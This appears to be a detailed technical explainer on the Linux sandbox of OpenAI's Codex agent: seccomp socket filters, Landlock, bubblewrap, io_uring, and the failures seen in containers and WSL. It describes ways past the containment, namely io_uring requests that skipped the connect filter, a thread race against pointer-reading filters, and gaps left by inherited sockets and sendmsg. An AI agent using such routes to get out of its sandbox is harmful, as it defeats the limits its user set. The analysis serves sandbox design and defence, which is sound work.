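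The point about `send` does not match the code. `recv` works because it uses `recvfrom`, but `send` uses `sendto`, which the filter blocked then and still blocked in May 2026. Programs can instead send data with `write`, which works on any connected socket.

Unlike `write`, `sendmsg` can also send a message to an address without connecting first, and it can pass open file descriptors to another process over a Unix socket. Whether this matters depends on which sockets a command can get.

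OpenAI's argument is sound for internet sockets, because a command cannot create one and `sendmsg` therefore has nothing to send through. The order of the changes mattered, because under the backwards rule of May 2025 a command could create an internet socket, and allowing `sendmsg` then would have let it send UDP messages to any address. The August correction had fixed this by December.

The command might still inherit an open socket from Codex, a risk Thompson had already raised in August. If the socket is connected, `write` works on it too, so `sendmsg` adds little. On an unconnected UDP socket, `sendmsg` also lets the command choose a destination. Bubblewrap's separate network namespace does not block an inherited socket, because a socket stays in the namespace where it was created. Protection therefore depends on Codex closing its sockets before it starts the command.

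Any command can create a Unix socket. The socket is harmless until the command connects it to something powerful, such as Docker's control socket, so Codex relies on blocking `connect`. It blocks the call for every socket because the filter cannot read the address. This leaves a small gap, because some Unix sockets accept messages sent with `sendmsg` without a connection.

Allowing `sendmsg` was reasonable because it fixed a problem and the sandbox still blocks ordinary internet access. If OpenAI applied its principle consistently, it could also stop blocking several other calls. `getsockopt` and `shutdown`, for example, do not help a command reach anything new, and blocking them can break tools that use only their own Unix sockets.

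### Proxy-routed mode

Some users want a command to reach a few approved sites, for example to download packages. Codex can then send the command's traffic through a proxy, which OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) describes as a local program that enforces the network policy. In this case, the seccomp filter must allow programs to create internet sockets, because they connect to the proxy over TCP.

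OpenAI added this second filter on 21 February 2026, in pull request 11293. viyatb-oai, in *feat(linux-sandbox): implement proxy-only egress via TCP-UDS-TCP bridge*, describes how the traffic travels:

1. The command runs in its own network namespace and connects to a TCP port on `127.0.0.1`. In this namespace, that address leads only to programs in the sandbox.
2. A bridge program listens on the port and passes the data on through a Unix socket, which works across network namespaces because it has a path in the file system.
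3. On the other side of the Unix socket, a second bridge program passes the data to the real proxy.
4. The proxy checks the request against the policy and contacts the site if the policy allows it.

The filter for this mode reverses the socket rule:

| Call | Restricted mode | Proxy-routed mode |
|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Unix family only | IPv4 and IPv6 only |
| `socketpair` | Unix family only | Unix family refused |
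| `connect`, `bind`, `listen` and the other network calls | Refused | Allowed |
| `ptrace`, memory access and `io_uring` calls | Refused | Refused |

In this mode, the filter lets programs open internet sockets freely, so Codex relies on the namespace to keep the command off the internet. Codex therefore uses this mode only with bubblewrap, never in legacy Landlock mode. The filter stops a command from bypassing the bridge through its own Unix socket. If the helper finds no valid local proxy address to route to, it stops with an error.

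Codex also installs a filter in sessions with a managed proxy, even if the policy would normally allow full network access. According to a comment in the code, this is because such sessions, for example those using `danger-full-access`, should "remain fail-closed".

Here `curl` can reach an approved site because it reads the proxy settings from its environment. A test server can listen on `127.0.0.1`, and tests in the same command can connect to it. `cargo clippy` should still fail at `socketpair`, as it did for Thompson in August 2025. According to the code, the rules prevent programs from bypassing the bridge. But a connected pair of stream sockets cannot reach the bridge's own socket, so refusing every Unix socket pair seems broader than necessary.

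Programs that ignore proxy settings also fail. OpenAI found on macOS that tools that query DNS servers directly, such as `dig`, ignore these settings. On Linux, such a tool can create its socket, but its namespace has no route to an outside DNS server. The user sees a timeout or an unreachable network instead of "operation not permitted", so it is harder to tell that the sandbox is the cause.

Recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also use a seccomp filter, according to Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting*. The filter blocks every new Unix socket, so `ssh` and `git push` cannot reach the program that holds the user's keys. The resulting error messages, such as "agent unreachable", do not mention a sandbox.

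### A list of refused calls or a list of allowed ones?

Codex's filter is a *deny list*, which allows every system call except those its rules refuse. Security engineers usually prefer an *allow list*, which permits only the calls it names. Linux gains new system calls nearly every year, and a deny list leaves each one open until someone reviews it and adds it to the list. For example, the `io_uring` calls came with Linux 5.1 in 2019, but Codex's list did not include them until February 2026, when viyatb-oai (2026) added them in *fix(linux-sandbox): block io_uring syscalls in no-network seccomp policy*.

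An allow list suits a program whose behaviour its developers know, such as one part of a web browser. Codex has to run whatever a project contains, including compilers, databases and test tools in any language. With an allow list, OpenAI would have to permit several hundred system calls and keep adding more. If a new version of the C library started using a call that was not on the list, ordinary programs could fail, even ones that don't use the network. Even a short list can cause trouble, as the changes of August and December 2025 show.

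The filter is a deny list, but its `socket` rule works as an allow list, permitting one address family and refusing all others. If Linux adds a new family, Codex will block it without a code change. This covers most of what the filter is for. The filter would still miss a new system call that creates a socket or reaches the network without going through `socket`, so a deny list is a reasonable choice only if OpenAI watches for such calls.

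### Why not use Landlock's port rules?

Codex already used Landlock for files when OpenAI wrote the filter, and Landlock can also block network connections. A program that handles Landlock's two TCP rights and adds no port rules can neither accept nor make TCP connections. Feldman's *Implement Landlock network restriction on Linux* describes how Zed, a code editor with its own coding agent, takes this approach.

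The seccomp filter is the better choice for a complete block:

- **Coverage.** Landlock's TCP rights leave UDP open, and UDP can carry data out of the machine just as well. Landlock gained limits on UDP only with version 10, in 2026. Codex's `socket` rule blocks both, along with every other family except `AF_UNIX`.
- **Older kernels.** Linux has supported seccomp filters since 2012, but Landlock's TCP limits need ABI version 4. The original kernels of Ubuntu 22.04 and Debian 12 are older than that. In Salaün's example of best-effort mode, the program simply drops both TCP rights on such a kernel. If Codex did this, a user who had turned the network off would still have it on.

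Feldman avoids the second problem by returning an error if the kernel cannot restrict the network, so the command does not run unprotected. Zed logs a warning if the kernel enforces only part of the ruleset. Returning an error is safer than silently dropping the rule, but it would have left Codex unable to run commands in its default mode on many machines.

Landlock's one advantage over the seccomp filter is that it can check which port a program uses. The seccomp filter cannot read the port because it is part of the address in the program's memory. A Landlock rule could let a test server use port 3000 and block all other TCP ports. But Landlock's port rules do not check the IP address, so a command allowed to connect to port 3000 on its own machine can also connect to port 3000 on any internet server. A separate network namespace is better for local test servers because it allows every local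 port and has no route out. Under bubblewrap, the command already has such a namespace, but Codex's restricted filter still blocks local servers.

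## Why can seccomp not inspect pointer arguments?

Codex's restricted filter allows `socket` only for Unix sockets, but it blocks `connect` for every kind of socket. It can check the kind of socket in a `socket` call because that argument is a plain number. `connect` instead takes a pointer to the destination address in the program's memory, which a seccomp filter cannot read.

### `socket` and `connect` side by side

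A program that contacts a web server makes two calls, and a filter would receive arguments like these:

```
socket(2, 1, 0)
connect(5, 0x7ffd3a10, 16)
```

In the first call, 2 stands for `AF_INET`, 1 for a stream connection and 0 for the default protocol. Codex's rule needs only the first number.

In the second call, 5 is the socket's file descriptor and 16 is the length of the destination address in bytes. The number between them is a *pointer*, the memory location where the address begins. That location holds the address family, followed by the port and IP address, or by the socket's path if the destination is a Unix socket. The filter receives the pointer but not the data stored there, and the pointer's value is unrelated to the destination. The other two numbers don't identify the destination either. Descriptor 5 could be any kind of socket, and the length doesn't reliably identify the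 family, because the kernel also accepts an IPv4 address with unused bytes after it.

Codex can therefore only allow `connect` to every destination or block it entirely. When network access is off, Codex blocks it, so commands also can't reach harmless Unix sockets, such as one belonging to a local test database.

A filter can usefully check whether a pointer is zero. The C function `send` fails under Codex's filter because it relies on `sendto`, to which it passes a zero address pointer, meaning "use the existing connection". If the filter refused `sendto` only when the address pointer was not zero, `send` would work on connected Unix sockets without letting a command do anything that `write` does not already allow.

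### Why the kernel does not let filters follow pointers

Seccomp filters are written in BPF, a small instruction language, and the kernel can check them before running them. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* explains that these filters may not *dereference* pointers, that is, read the memory they point to. This prevents *time of check to time of use* flaws, in which something changes between a security check and the action it was meant to control.

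A program passes system call arguments in processor registers. The kernel saves the registers when the call begins, so the filter and the rest of the kernel work with the same numbers. But all threads of a process share its memory and can change it at any moment.

Suppose filters could follow pointers, and Codex used this to allow `connect` only to a test database at `/home/ana/project/db.sock`. A malicious test with two threads could then cause the following:

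1. The first thread stores the database's address in memory and calls `connect`.
2. The filter reads the address, finds the database and allows the call.
3. The second thread overwrites the same memory with the address of Docker's control socket.
4. The kernel copies the address from the program's memory in order to make the connection. It gets Docker's address.
5. The kernel connects the first thread to Docker.

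The time between steps 2 and 4 is tiny, but the test could try again thousands of times and would need to succeed only once. A non-malicious program would almost never run into this by accident. A filter that followed pointers would therefore stop most of the model's mistakes, but hostile code from a repository could bypass it, and that is when a sandbox matters most. According to the documentation, the flaw is common in tools that intercept system calls.

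Other threads cannot change a thread's registers, but a process that traces it with `ptrace` can change them and replace its system call. The documentation therefore warns sandbox developers not to allow `ptrace` without extreme care, even between sandboxed processes. Codex's filter follows this advice.

The documentation also describes filtering as a way to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, not as a sandbox by itself. It suggests a Linux security module for decisions about what a program may do. Codex goes beyond this by using a filter to enforce a network policy. This works because the policy "no internet sockets" depends on a number in a register, which the filter can read.

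### Why file rules need another layer

A program usually opens a file with `openat`, which takes four arguments: a descriptor for the starting directory, a pointer to the path, a set of flags and the permissions for a new file. A seccomp filter can read the flags, so Codex could refuse every `openat` call that asks to write. But it could not make an exception for the project folder, because the folder's name is in the path and the filter cannot follow the pointer to read it. In the *zerobox-linux-sandbox* source, Codex's filter has no rule for `openat`.

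Even if seccomp could read the path safely, that would not be enough to enforce a file rule. `build/out.txt` can refer to different files depending on the working directory, and `build` may be a symbolic link to a folder outside the project. Another process could also replace `build` with such a link just after the check, which would have the same effect as changing the path in memory after the check.

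In legacy Landlock mode, the kernel avoids both problems by copying the path into its own memory once, following it to a file, and only then applying the Landlock rules to that file's place in the directory tree. If a thread changes the original text afterwards, the change has no effect because the kernel no longer uses that text. With Bubblewrap, the default since March 2026, the kernel also finds the file before checking whether its mount is read-only.

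### Flags inside a structure

Newer system calls often pass even their flags through a pointer, so a filter can't inspect them. The older `clone`, which starts a process or thread, takes its flags as a number, so a filter can check for the flag that requests a new user namespace. `clone3` takes a pointer to a structure that contains the flags, and the structure's size as a second argument. Kernel developers like this design because they can add fields later without creating another system call. `openat2` also uses a structure for the flags that `openat` takes directly.

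The table shows what a filter receives for each call and what Codex's restricted filter did with it as of May 2026:

| Call | The filter receives | Only in memory | Codex's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| `socket` | Family, type, protocol | – | Refuses all but Unix sockets |
| `connect` | Descriptor, address length | Destination | Refuses |
| `openat` | Directory descriptor, flags, permissions | Path | Allows |
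| `openat2` | Directory descriptor, structure size | Path, flags, permissions | Allows |
| `clone` | Flags | – | Allows |
| `clone3` | Structure size | Flags | Allows |
| `io_uring_enter` | Queue descriptor, number of operations | The operations | Refuses |

Codex lets commands create namespaces, so its present policy does not depend on the `clone3` flags that seccomp cannot read. If OpenAI wanted the filter to forbid new user namespaces, Codex could test the flags of `clone` but would have to refuse `clone3` completely. The choice of error would then matter, because recent versions of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, start threads with `clone3` and fall back to `clone` if the call fails with "function not implemented". Codex's filter returns "operation not permitted" for every match, which would stop programs from creating threads, so OpenAI would need a second filter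 with a different error. Landlock version 12, expected in Linux 7.4, would make the decision inside the kernel instead.

### Operations that never become system calls

With `io_uring`, a program can do its work without making a separate system call for each operation. It was designed for speed. The program shares two queues with the kernel, one for requests and one for results, and uses three calls to manage them:

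- `io_uring_setup` creates the queues and returns a file descriptor for them.
- `io_uring_register` attaches files, memory or restrictions to them.
- `io_uring_enter` tells the kernel to process the waiting requests, and can submit many at once.

Each io_uring request names an operation, such as reading a file or connecting a socket. A program that connects through io_uring never calls `connect`, so the kernel never runs a seccomp filter on that operation. The filter can check the call to `io_uring_enter`, but the call's arguments include only the number of requests, not the operations they name. In one mode, the kernel polls the request queue itself, so the program can submit requests without that call.

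Seccomp's developers were slow to notice how many ordinary system calls `io_uring` could replace. In 2020, Jann Horn pointed out that these already included `connect` and `sendmsg`. Kees Cook, who works on seccomp, replied that he had thought `io_uring` was "strictly for I/O ... like it's named" (Edge 2020, *Seccomp and deep argument inspection*).

Codex closed this route in February 2026 with pull request 10814, in which viyatb-oai added one line for each of the three calls. Before then, the filter refused `socket` and `connect` but let a program request the same operations through a queue. Codex's Landlock rules, then still the default, covered only files, so nothing else in the sandbox would have stopped such a connection on a kernel that offers `io_uring`. Landlock's file rules also covered requests made through the queue, because the kernel applies them inside the file operation itself.

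Refusing `io_uring_setup` stops a command from creating queues. The other two rules also protect against a queue that a command inherits from Codex as an open descriptor. Many programs that use `io_uring` for fast file access can switch to ordinary calls when setup fails, but those that depend on it will not run.

### The new `io_uring` filters of 2026

For years, sandbox developers using seccomp could only allow or refuse `io_uring` as a whole. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, calls this unfortunate and says it has held `io_uring` back. An existing mechanism could turn individual operations on or off for one queue, but it could not express a rule such as "create Unix sockets only", and the program that created the queue had to set it up.

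Axboe's change lets a process attach BPF filters to particular io_uring operations. Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the *History log of /linux/io_uring/bpf_filter.c*, and it arrived in Linux 7.0, as *Linux 7.0 Adds Support for BPF Filtering to IO_uring* reports. The kernel runs these filters after it copies the operation's details into its own memory, so the filter and the operation use the same copy, which another thread cannot change.

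A process can apply a filter to one queue or to itself. According to Linux man-pages' *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, a filter that a process applies to itself is as permanent as a seccomp filter and follows the same rules on inheritance and no_new_privs. It covers only queues that the process creates afterwards. Operations without a filter remain allowed unless the process sets a flag that denies them all.

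In Linux 7.0, filters could check the family, type and protocol of a new socket, and the flags and permissions of a request to open a file, but not the file's path. Kar added support for `connect` in May 2026, and the commit history of Linux 7.2.2 includes the patch. A filter can now check the port and IP address of a connection over IPv4 or IPv6. For a Unix socket, it can check only the family.

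Such a check can also easily go wrong. If a program gives an address length of zero, the kernel copies no address, and its buffer may still hold the destination of an earlier connection. Kar's patch checks the length first and leaves the fields at zero if the length is too short.

As a result, a sandbox on Linux 7.2 or later can limit `io_uring` connections to port 3000 on `127.0.0.1`, although seccomp still cannot do this for an ordinary `connect`. For Codex, the main benefit of the new filters would be to let programs use `io_uring` for files while the network is off. That seems too small a gain for the extra code, unless users report many tools that need `io_uring`. Codex would also have to keep the blanket refusal for older kernels, and a second set of network rules could become inconsistent with the first.

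### Asking another process to decide

Seccomp has a feature called *user notification* that can look behind a pointer. Instead of allowing or refusing a call, the filter hands it to another process, the *supervisor*. The kernel pauses the thread that made the call, and the supervisor can read the program's memory, including a path or a network address. It can then do one of three things:

- return an error to the program
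- carry out the operation itself and return the result
- tell the kernel to continue with the original call

The third choice, letting the call continue, brings the flaw back because another thread can change the memory while the supervisor is deciding, and the kernel reads it again before running the call. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* therefore warns that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should let a call continue only if another part of the kernel would block a dangerous version of it.

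The kernel's seccomp documentation advises a supervisor to copy the arguments into its own memory before deciding, which "allows for an atomic decision on syscall arguments". The copy helps only if the supervisor acts on it, for example by opening the file itself and passing the descriptor to the program. If the kernel continues the original call, it ignores the copy, so this advice is consistent with the other page.

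A supervisor that opens files for the program must do so from the program's working directory and without using permissions the program lacks, or it becomes a confused deputy. A signal can interrupt the program's call and invalidate the memory the supervisor read, so the supervisor must also check that the call is still waiting. It would have to repeat this work for every file a build opens, and large builds open many thousands.

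A sandbox has no practical way to perform `clone3` on a program's behalf, because the new process has to be a copy of the caller. A reader comment under LWN's *clone3() + seccomp = bad* (2025) gives the example of Syd, a sandbox that must prevent new namespaces. If Syd reads the flags, judges them safe and lets the call continue, the program has time to change them before the kernel reads them.

### Attempts to make user notification safe

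Coding agents have made this old problem more urgent. *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp* (Wang, 2026) proposed a fix for Sandlock, a sandbox for AI agents that runs without administrator rights and uses user notification. Sandlock is meant to apply rules such as "open this path only if it is below an allowed folder". Wang wrote on 3 May that, without the fix, Sandlock had to accept the race or run with extra privileges.

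In the first version, the kernel copied the arguments when the supervisor asked for them and used the same copies when the call continued. This required the code that reads paths, socket addresses and other arguments to look for a stored copy first. Brauner (2026) called the change to the kernel's path code "not acceptable at all".

Wang's second version had the supervisor describe a replacement call for the kernel to run. Lutomirski (2026) objected on the mailing list that most system calls have no entry point for this, so wide coverage could mean adding many entry points just for this feature. He also disliked describing the threat as "adversarial AI agents". In his view, the relevant case is several tasks that run untrusted code and may share memory, whoever wrote the code.

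Lutomirski suggested instead that the supervisor own memory that the program can read but not change, and that the kernel point the arguments there. Later versions adopted this idea. Even so, in an exchange quoted by Wang, Cook wrote on 23 June that he would "rather not try to have a USER_NOTIF security boundary" because of the many corner cases. At that point, Sandlock was using a slow workaround based on `ptrace`.

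On 24 July, Wang posted the seventh version, still as a proposal. According to Wang's documentation for the fifth version, the feature covers only pointers to data that the kernel reads, and excludes the calls that start processes. It would therefore let a filter safely check the path in `openat` or the address in `connect`, but not the flags in `clone3`.

This would be a large change for Codex. The helper currently disappears when the command starts, but user notification needs a process that keeps running and answers correctly until the command ends. A mistake in that process could allow a forbidden call or leave a build hanging. The main benefit would be exceptions for `connect`, since Landlock and bubblewrap already handle file paths.

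### Teaching seccomp to read structures

The other proposal keeps the decision inside the kernel. Kernel developers discussed it at a conference in 2019 without reaching a conclusion, as jake (2019) reported in *Deep argument inspection for seccomp*. According to Edge, Cook's preferred plan in 2020 was for seccomp to copy a call's structure once and have both the filter and the system call use that copy. The plan would apply only to newer calls with expandable structures, such as `clone3` and `openat2`.

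The plan ran into several obstacles:

- Programs and kernels may disagree about the size of a structure, because each can be newer than the other. A filter needs a way to reject fields it doesn't know without breaking programs that leave them empty.
- The simple form of BPF that seccomp uses is frozen, so developers cannot add an instruction for that check. Cook did not want to switch to the newer, more powerful form, which changes often and would expose more kernel code to the filter.
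- Some structures contain further pointers. Torvalds refused to make seccomp more complicated for them.

Edge thought the feature might appear before the end of 2020. Four years later, Sarai's *seccomp and pointers* presented it as only a rough design and left open how to check filters when the amount of data varies between calls. The kernel documentation for Linux 7.1 still rules out following pointers.

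This plan would help a sandbox inspect the flags of `clone3`, but it would do little for Codex's current rules. A filter still could not read the path in `openat2`, which is separate from the structure, and the plan was not written for `connect`. Codex allows `sendmsg`, but its destination is behind a pointer inside a structure, the case Torvalds rejected.

### Checks inside the operation

Linux security modules avoid the problem because the kernel calls them from *hooks*, fixed places in its code that it normally reaches only after copying or resolving the arguments. For `connect`, Landlock's TCP rules use the kernel's copy of the address, so another thread cannot replace the port after the check. The same hook applies to connections requested through `io_uring`.

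Hooks are the best of these options for a rule that depends on a destination or a file, and they need no supervisor process. But a module can control only operations that have a suitable hook, and Landlock adds new controls gradually. Its rule for Unix sockets with a path arrived only in Linux 7.1, so on older kernels Codex would still have to refuse `connect` in the filter.

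## What happens on kernels and in containers that lack support?

Some machines lack Landlock, and others block the user namespaces that bubblewrap normally needs. In both cases, the sandbox helper stops with an error and the command does not run. Since March 2026, Landlock has been a fallback that the user must choose, so Codex doesn't switch to it from bubblewrap automatically.

### Why Landlock can be missing

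Landlock was added in Linux 5.13 and must be enabled at build time with `CONFIG_SECURITY_LANDLOCK=y`. On a kernel without Landlock, its system calls fail with `ENOSYS` ("function not implemented").

A kernel can include Landlock without starting it. At boot, the kernel starts only the security modules listed in the build option `CONFIG_LSM`, or in the boot parameter `lsm=` if it is set. If Landlock is not on the list, its system calls fail with `EOPNOTSUPP` ("operation not supported").

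**A container can block Landlock calls.** Docker and Podman apply their own seccomp filter, called a *profile*, to each container. The profile is an allow list, so if it omits the Landlock calls, they fail, usually with `EPERM`, even if the kernel has Landlock enabled.

Some systems run Linux programs by imitating the kernel's system calls instead of using an ordinary Linux kernel. If they do not imitate Landlock's system calls, a program that calls them also gets `ENOSYS`.

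An outdated container profile can produce the same error as an outdated kernel. When a system call is newer than every call in the profile, Docker's low-level runtime, runc, returns `ENOSYS` instead of `EPERM` so that programs fall back to older methods.

### How to find the cause

The most reliable check is the version query. This command sends it from Python on either of the processor types that Codex's filter supports:

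```
python3 -c 'import ctypes; c = ctypes.CDLL(None, use_errno=True); print(c.syscall(444, None, 0, 1), ctypes.get_errno())'
```

Here 444 is the number of `landlock_create_ruleset`, and the final 1 is the flag that asks for the version.

| Output | Error | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| A positive number, then 0 | None | Landlock is on, and the first number is its ABI version |
| `-1 38` | `ENOSYS` | The kernel is older than 5.13 or lacks Landlock, or the environment does not implement the calls |
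| `-1 95` | `EOPNOTSUPP` | The kernel contains Landlock but did not start it at boot |
| `-1 1` | `EPERM` | A container's profile refuses the call |

The user has to run the Landlock version query where Codex runs, which may be inside a container. If the query returns a version on the host but an error in the container, the container is causing the error. The kernel log line "landlock: Up and running" cannot show this because it describes only the kernel. Searching the log also requires administrator rights, which a container often lacks.

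To fix `EOPNOTSUPP`, an administrator has to change the boot parameters. Salaün describes the steps:

1. Look up the built-in list, for example with `grep CONFIG_LSM= /boot/config-$(uname -r)`.
2. Look for an `lsm=` entry in `/proc/cmdline`, which contains the parameters of the current boot.
3. In the boot loader's configuration, set `lsm=` to the existing list with `landlock,` in front. If the list was `lockdown,yama,integrity,apparmor`, the new entry is `lsm=landlock,lockdown,yama,integrity,apparmor`.
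4. Restart and search the kernel log for "landlock".

The `lsm=` parameter replaces the whole list of modules, so the entry must include the existing ones. An administrator who wrote only `lsm=landlock` on Ubuntu would switch off AppArmor, which protects many other programs there.

### What Codex does when the kernel enforces nothing

In legacy Landlock mode, Codex relies on Landlock's Rust library, whose documentation describes its aim as the strictest configuration that the running kernel allows. On a kernel without Landlock, that configuration is empty, and the library reports "not enforced" instead of an error. In the January 2026 code, Codex turns that report into an error of its own, and the command does not start. The copy of the error text in *zerobox-linux-sandbox* reads:

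> sandbox error: Landlock was not able to fully enforce all sandbox rules

This wording misleadingly suggests that some rules are in force, but Codex returns the error only when none are. The error's short name, `LandlockRestrict`, also appears in OpenAI's pull requests.

The message is also the same whether the cause is a missing module, a boot setting or a container profile. The package manager pacman gives more specific errors. In *Deal with landlock error without using DisableSandbox option* (2025), an Arch Linux forum thread, a user reported that pacman's Landlock sandbox failed in a Docker container. Another participant pointed out that on a kernel without Landlock, pacman would have printed a different message identifying the kernel as the cause.

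Codex runs its usual check for refusals on the helper's error message. The message contains "sandbox" and "landlock", two of the words Codex looks for, so Codex normally concludes that the sandbox stopped the command. On these machines, however, every sandboxed command fails, whatever it does. Under `on-request`, the model can ask the user to approve a run outside the sandbox. Under `never`, an automated job fails at its first sandboxed command.

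Refusing to run is the right default, since a user who chose `workspace-write` expects limits. But Codex then asks for approval to run every command without the sandbox, including harmless ones. A user who approves them all has no sandbox for the session, and may not realise that one boot parameter would have restored it.

### Docker, Podman and gVisor

OpenAI's *codex-cli* (2025) records a test on 1 May 2025, when the Node.js version of Codex first used Landlock. The sandbox worked on Ubuntu 24.04 but not in a Linux container on a Mac, so the developer added a detailed error message for that case. Docker on a Mac runs containers in a Linux virtual machine, so whether Landlock is available depends on that virtual machine's kernel, which the user normally never sees.

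Docker's default seccomp profile has allowed Landlock's three system calls since Docker Engine 23.0, released in early 2023. Podman reads its profile from a file, usually `/usr/share/containers/seccomp.json`. Many distributions ship that file in a separate package, so you can tell whether Podman allows the calls by searching the file for "landlock", but not from the Podman version.

If the container's seccomp profile is too old to allow the three Landlock system calls, an administrator can replace it with one that does. This adds little risk, because a process can use these calls only to restrict itself. Disabling the profile would also make Landlock available, but it would allow every other call the profile blocks.

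*gVisor* is a container runtime from Google that handles a container's system calls in its own program instead of passing them to the host's kernel. It has long lacked Landlock, so legacy mode fails there even on a host running the newest Linux kernel, though a later release could add the calls. gVisor implements seccomp filters, so it can still enforce Codex's network rules. A user can usually recognise gVisor by running `dmesg`, which prints "Starting gVisor".

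### How OverlayFS affects rules inside containers

Most containers store their files on *OverlayFS*, a file system that combines several directories, called layers, into one merged directory that looks to programs like an ordinary file tree. The read-only lower layers hold the container's image, and the upper layer collects changes.

Landlock treats each OverlayFS layer and the merged directory as separate trees, so a rule on a layer does not apply to the merged directory, or vice versa. With a bind mount, a rule on either the source or the destination applies to any path that passes through it.

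This causes no trouble if Codex runs inside the container, because Codex opens `/` and the writable roots as the container sees them, so its rules attach to the merged tree that its commands use.

A Landlock rule on an overlay's layer does not apply to the merged directory, which matters when one process can reach both. Suppose Ana runs Codex on the host in legacy mode, and a build tool has already mounted an overlay at `/home/ana/merged`, with its upper layer in her project. Codex's rule on the project lets a command change files in the upper layer directly, but the command cannot write to `/home/ana/merged`, even though a change there would end up in the same layer. To allow that, Ana would have to add the merged directory as a writable root. A command cannot create such an overlay itself, because Landlock's file rules forbid mounting.

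The project folder in a development container is usually a bind mount from the host, so a rule that allows writing there lets commands change the files on Ana's machine. Those changes remain after the container is removed.

### WSL1 and WSL2

The Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) runs Linux programs on Windows. WSL1 translates their system calls into Windows operations, whereas WSL2 runs a real Linux kernel in a virtual machine.

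OpenAI supported WSL1 through Codex 0.114 and dropped it in 0.115, when bubblewrap became the default, because WSL1 cannot create the user namespaces that bubblewrap needs. It is unclear how well the sandbox worked there before. WSL1's reported kernel version is Linux 4.4, which long predates Landlock, so the January 2026 code should have returned its error for any command that needed file rules. OpenAI's support for WSL1 may have meant only that Codex itself ran there.

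In version 0.115, commands on WSL1 failed with a raw bubblewrap error. Pull request 17559, of 12 April 2026, made Codex detect WSL1 and reject such commands with a clear message before starting bubblewrap. Codex checks the kernel description in `/proc/version`. It follows an explicit marker such as "WSL2" if there is one, and assumes WSL1 if the text contains "Microsoft" without such a marker. Legacy mode does not help, because WSL1 also lacks Landlock. Users can convert the installation to WSL2 or run Codex directly on Windows, which has its own sandbox.

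WSL2 follows the normal bubblewrap path. For legacy mode, Landlock's presence depends on the kernel, which normally comes from Microsoft rather than the installed distribution, so the version query is the best test. WSL2 has no boot loader to edit, so a user who gets `EOPNOTSUPP` has to set the `lsm=` list through `kernelCommandLine` in the Windows file `.wslconfig`.

### The newer failure: no user namespaces

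Bubblewrap doesn't need Landlock, so the switch to it in March 2026 removed the failures above for most users. It also introduced a different failure, because many systems now limit who may create a user namespace.

Codex had this problem earlier, in January 2026, when the helper briefly used a user namespace to make `.git` and `.codex` read-only before applying Landlock. On systems that didn't allow the namespace, the whole sandbox failed. In pull request 9250, OpenAI made the helper skip the read-only mounts in that case and continue with Landlock alone, so commands ran again but could change `.git`. OpenAI removed the mounts altogether the next day.

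Recent Ubuntu releases use AppArmor to restrict user namespaces for ordinary programs, and exempt particular programs through profiles. According to Launchpad's *Unprivileged user namespace restrictions break various applications*, Ubuntu's developers decided against profiles for `unshare` and `setns` because every Ubuntu system has these tools and any malicious program could use them to get around the restriction. The page describes the same risk for `bwrap`. Ubuntu's later `bwrap` profile addresses it by letting bubblewrap use capabilities in its namespace while withholding them from the programs it starts.

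That profile, `bwrap-userns-restrict`, names one path, `/usr/bin/bwrap`. Codex 0.115.0 used a bubblewrap of its own, compiled into the Codex program, and the exception did not cover it. Users reported in issue 14919 that the system's `bwrap` worked while Codex's copy failed with messages such as these:

- `bwrap: setting up uid map: Permission denied`
- `bwrap: loopback: Failed RTM_NEWADDR: Operation not permitted`

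OpenAI fixed this on 17 March 2026, in pull request 14963, by using `/usr/bin/bwrap` if it exists and the bundled copy otherwise. By late April, Codex was using the first `bwrap` on the search path, which also works on systems that install it elsewhere. On Ubuntu, this change can bring the old problem back if a user has another copy in their home directory that comes first on the path.

Codex now warns at startup if it finds no `bwrap` or if bubblewrap cannot create a user namespace. Previously, the user learned of the fault only when a command failed. Commands still fail until the user fixes the cause. Codex would probably count both messages above as sandbox refusals, because they contain "permission denied" and "operation not permitted". The user would then get the same repeated requests to leave the sandbox as on a kernel without Landlock.

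There are two remedies, and they differ in what they give up. The first is to install the distribution's own `bubblewrap` package, as OpenAI advises, and to check with `sudo aa-status` that AppArmor has loaded a profile for `bwrap`. The second, which OpenAI also lists, is to switch off Ubuntu's restriction:

```
sudo sysctl -w kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns=0
```

This lasts until the next restart, and a file in `/etc/sysctl.d` can make it permanent. It lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, including malicious ones that could attack the kernel through a user namespace. An answer on Launchpad explains that a portable program may still need it because an AppArmor profile requires a fixed location, which a program that users unpack into their home directories doesn't have. Codex's bundled copy has the same problem. The package is the better choice wherever the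 user can install it, since it exempts one program rather than all.

Docker's default profile blocks a container from creating namespaces unless it has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a capability that covers much of what an administrator can do. Bubblewrap needs namespaces, so it usually fails in an ordinary Docker container, where Landlock may work.

Bubblewrap doesn't create a user namespace for root unless the caller requests one. In a container whose root user lacks `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, it then fails with "Operation not permitted" when it tries to create the other namespaces. A March 2026 change, *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns*, makes Codex always request a user namespace, which gives bubblewrap the capabilities it needs to create the others. This works only if the container allows user namespaces.

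Some containers allow the namespaces but not a fresh `/proc`. OpenAI provides the helper option `--no-proc` for them. The command then sees the container's existing process list instead of a private one.

A user can test the sandbox without involving the model by running `codex sandbox linux -- true`. Because `true` does nothing and succeeds, any error comes from the sandbox.

### Support by environment

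The table describes Codex as of late April 2026, with network access off. The seccomp column shows only whether the kernel accepts Codex's filter. If the file layer fails, the command does not run, even where the filter would have worked.

| Environment | Legacy Landlock mode | Bubblewrap mode | Seccomp filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel older than 5.13, or without Landlock | Command does not run | Works if the system allows user namespaces | Works |
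| Landlock off at boot | Command does not run | Works if the system allows user namespaces | Works |
| Ubuntu with the AppArmor limit | Works | Works with the system's `bwrap` and its profile; the bundled copy fails | Works |
| Docker, default profile | Works from Engine 23.0 if the kernel has Landlock on | Usually fails | Works |
| Podman, default profile | Works if the profile lists the calls and the kernel has Landlock on | Depends on the profile and the container's options | Works |
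| gVisor | Command does not run | Needs testing | Works |
| WSL1 | Command does not run | Codex rejects the command | Not reached |
| WSL2 | Depends on the kernel's build and boot settings | Works | Works |

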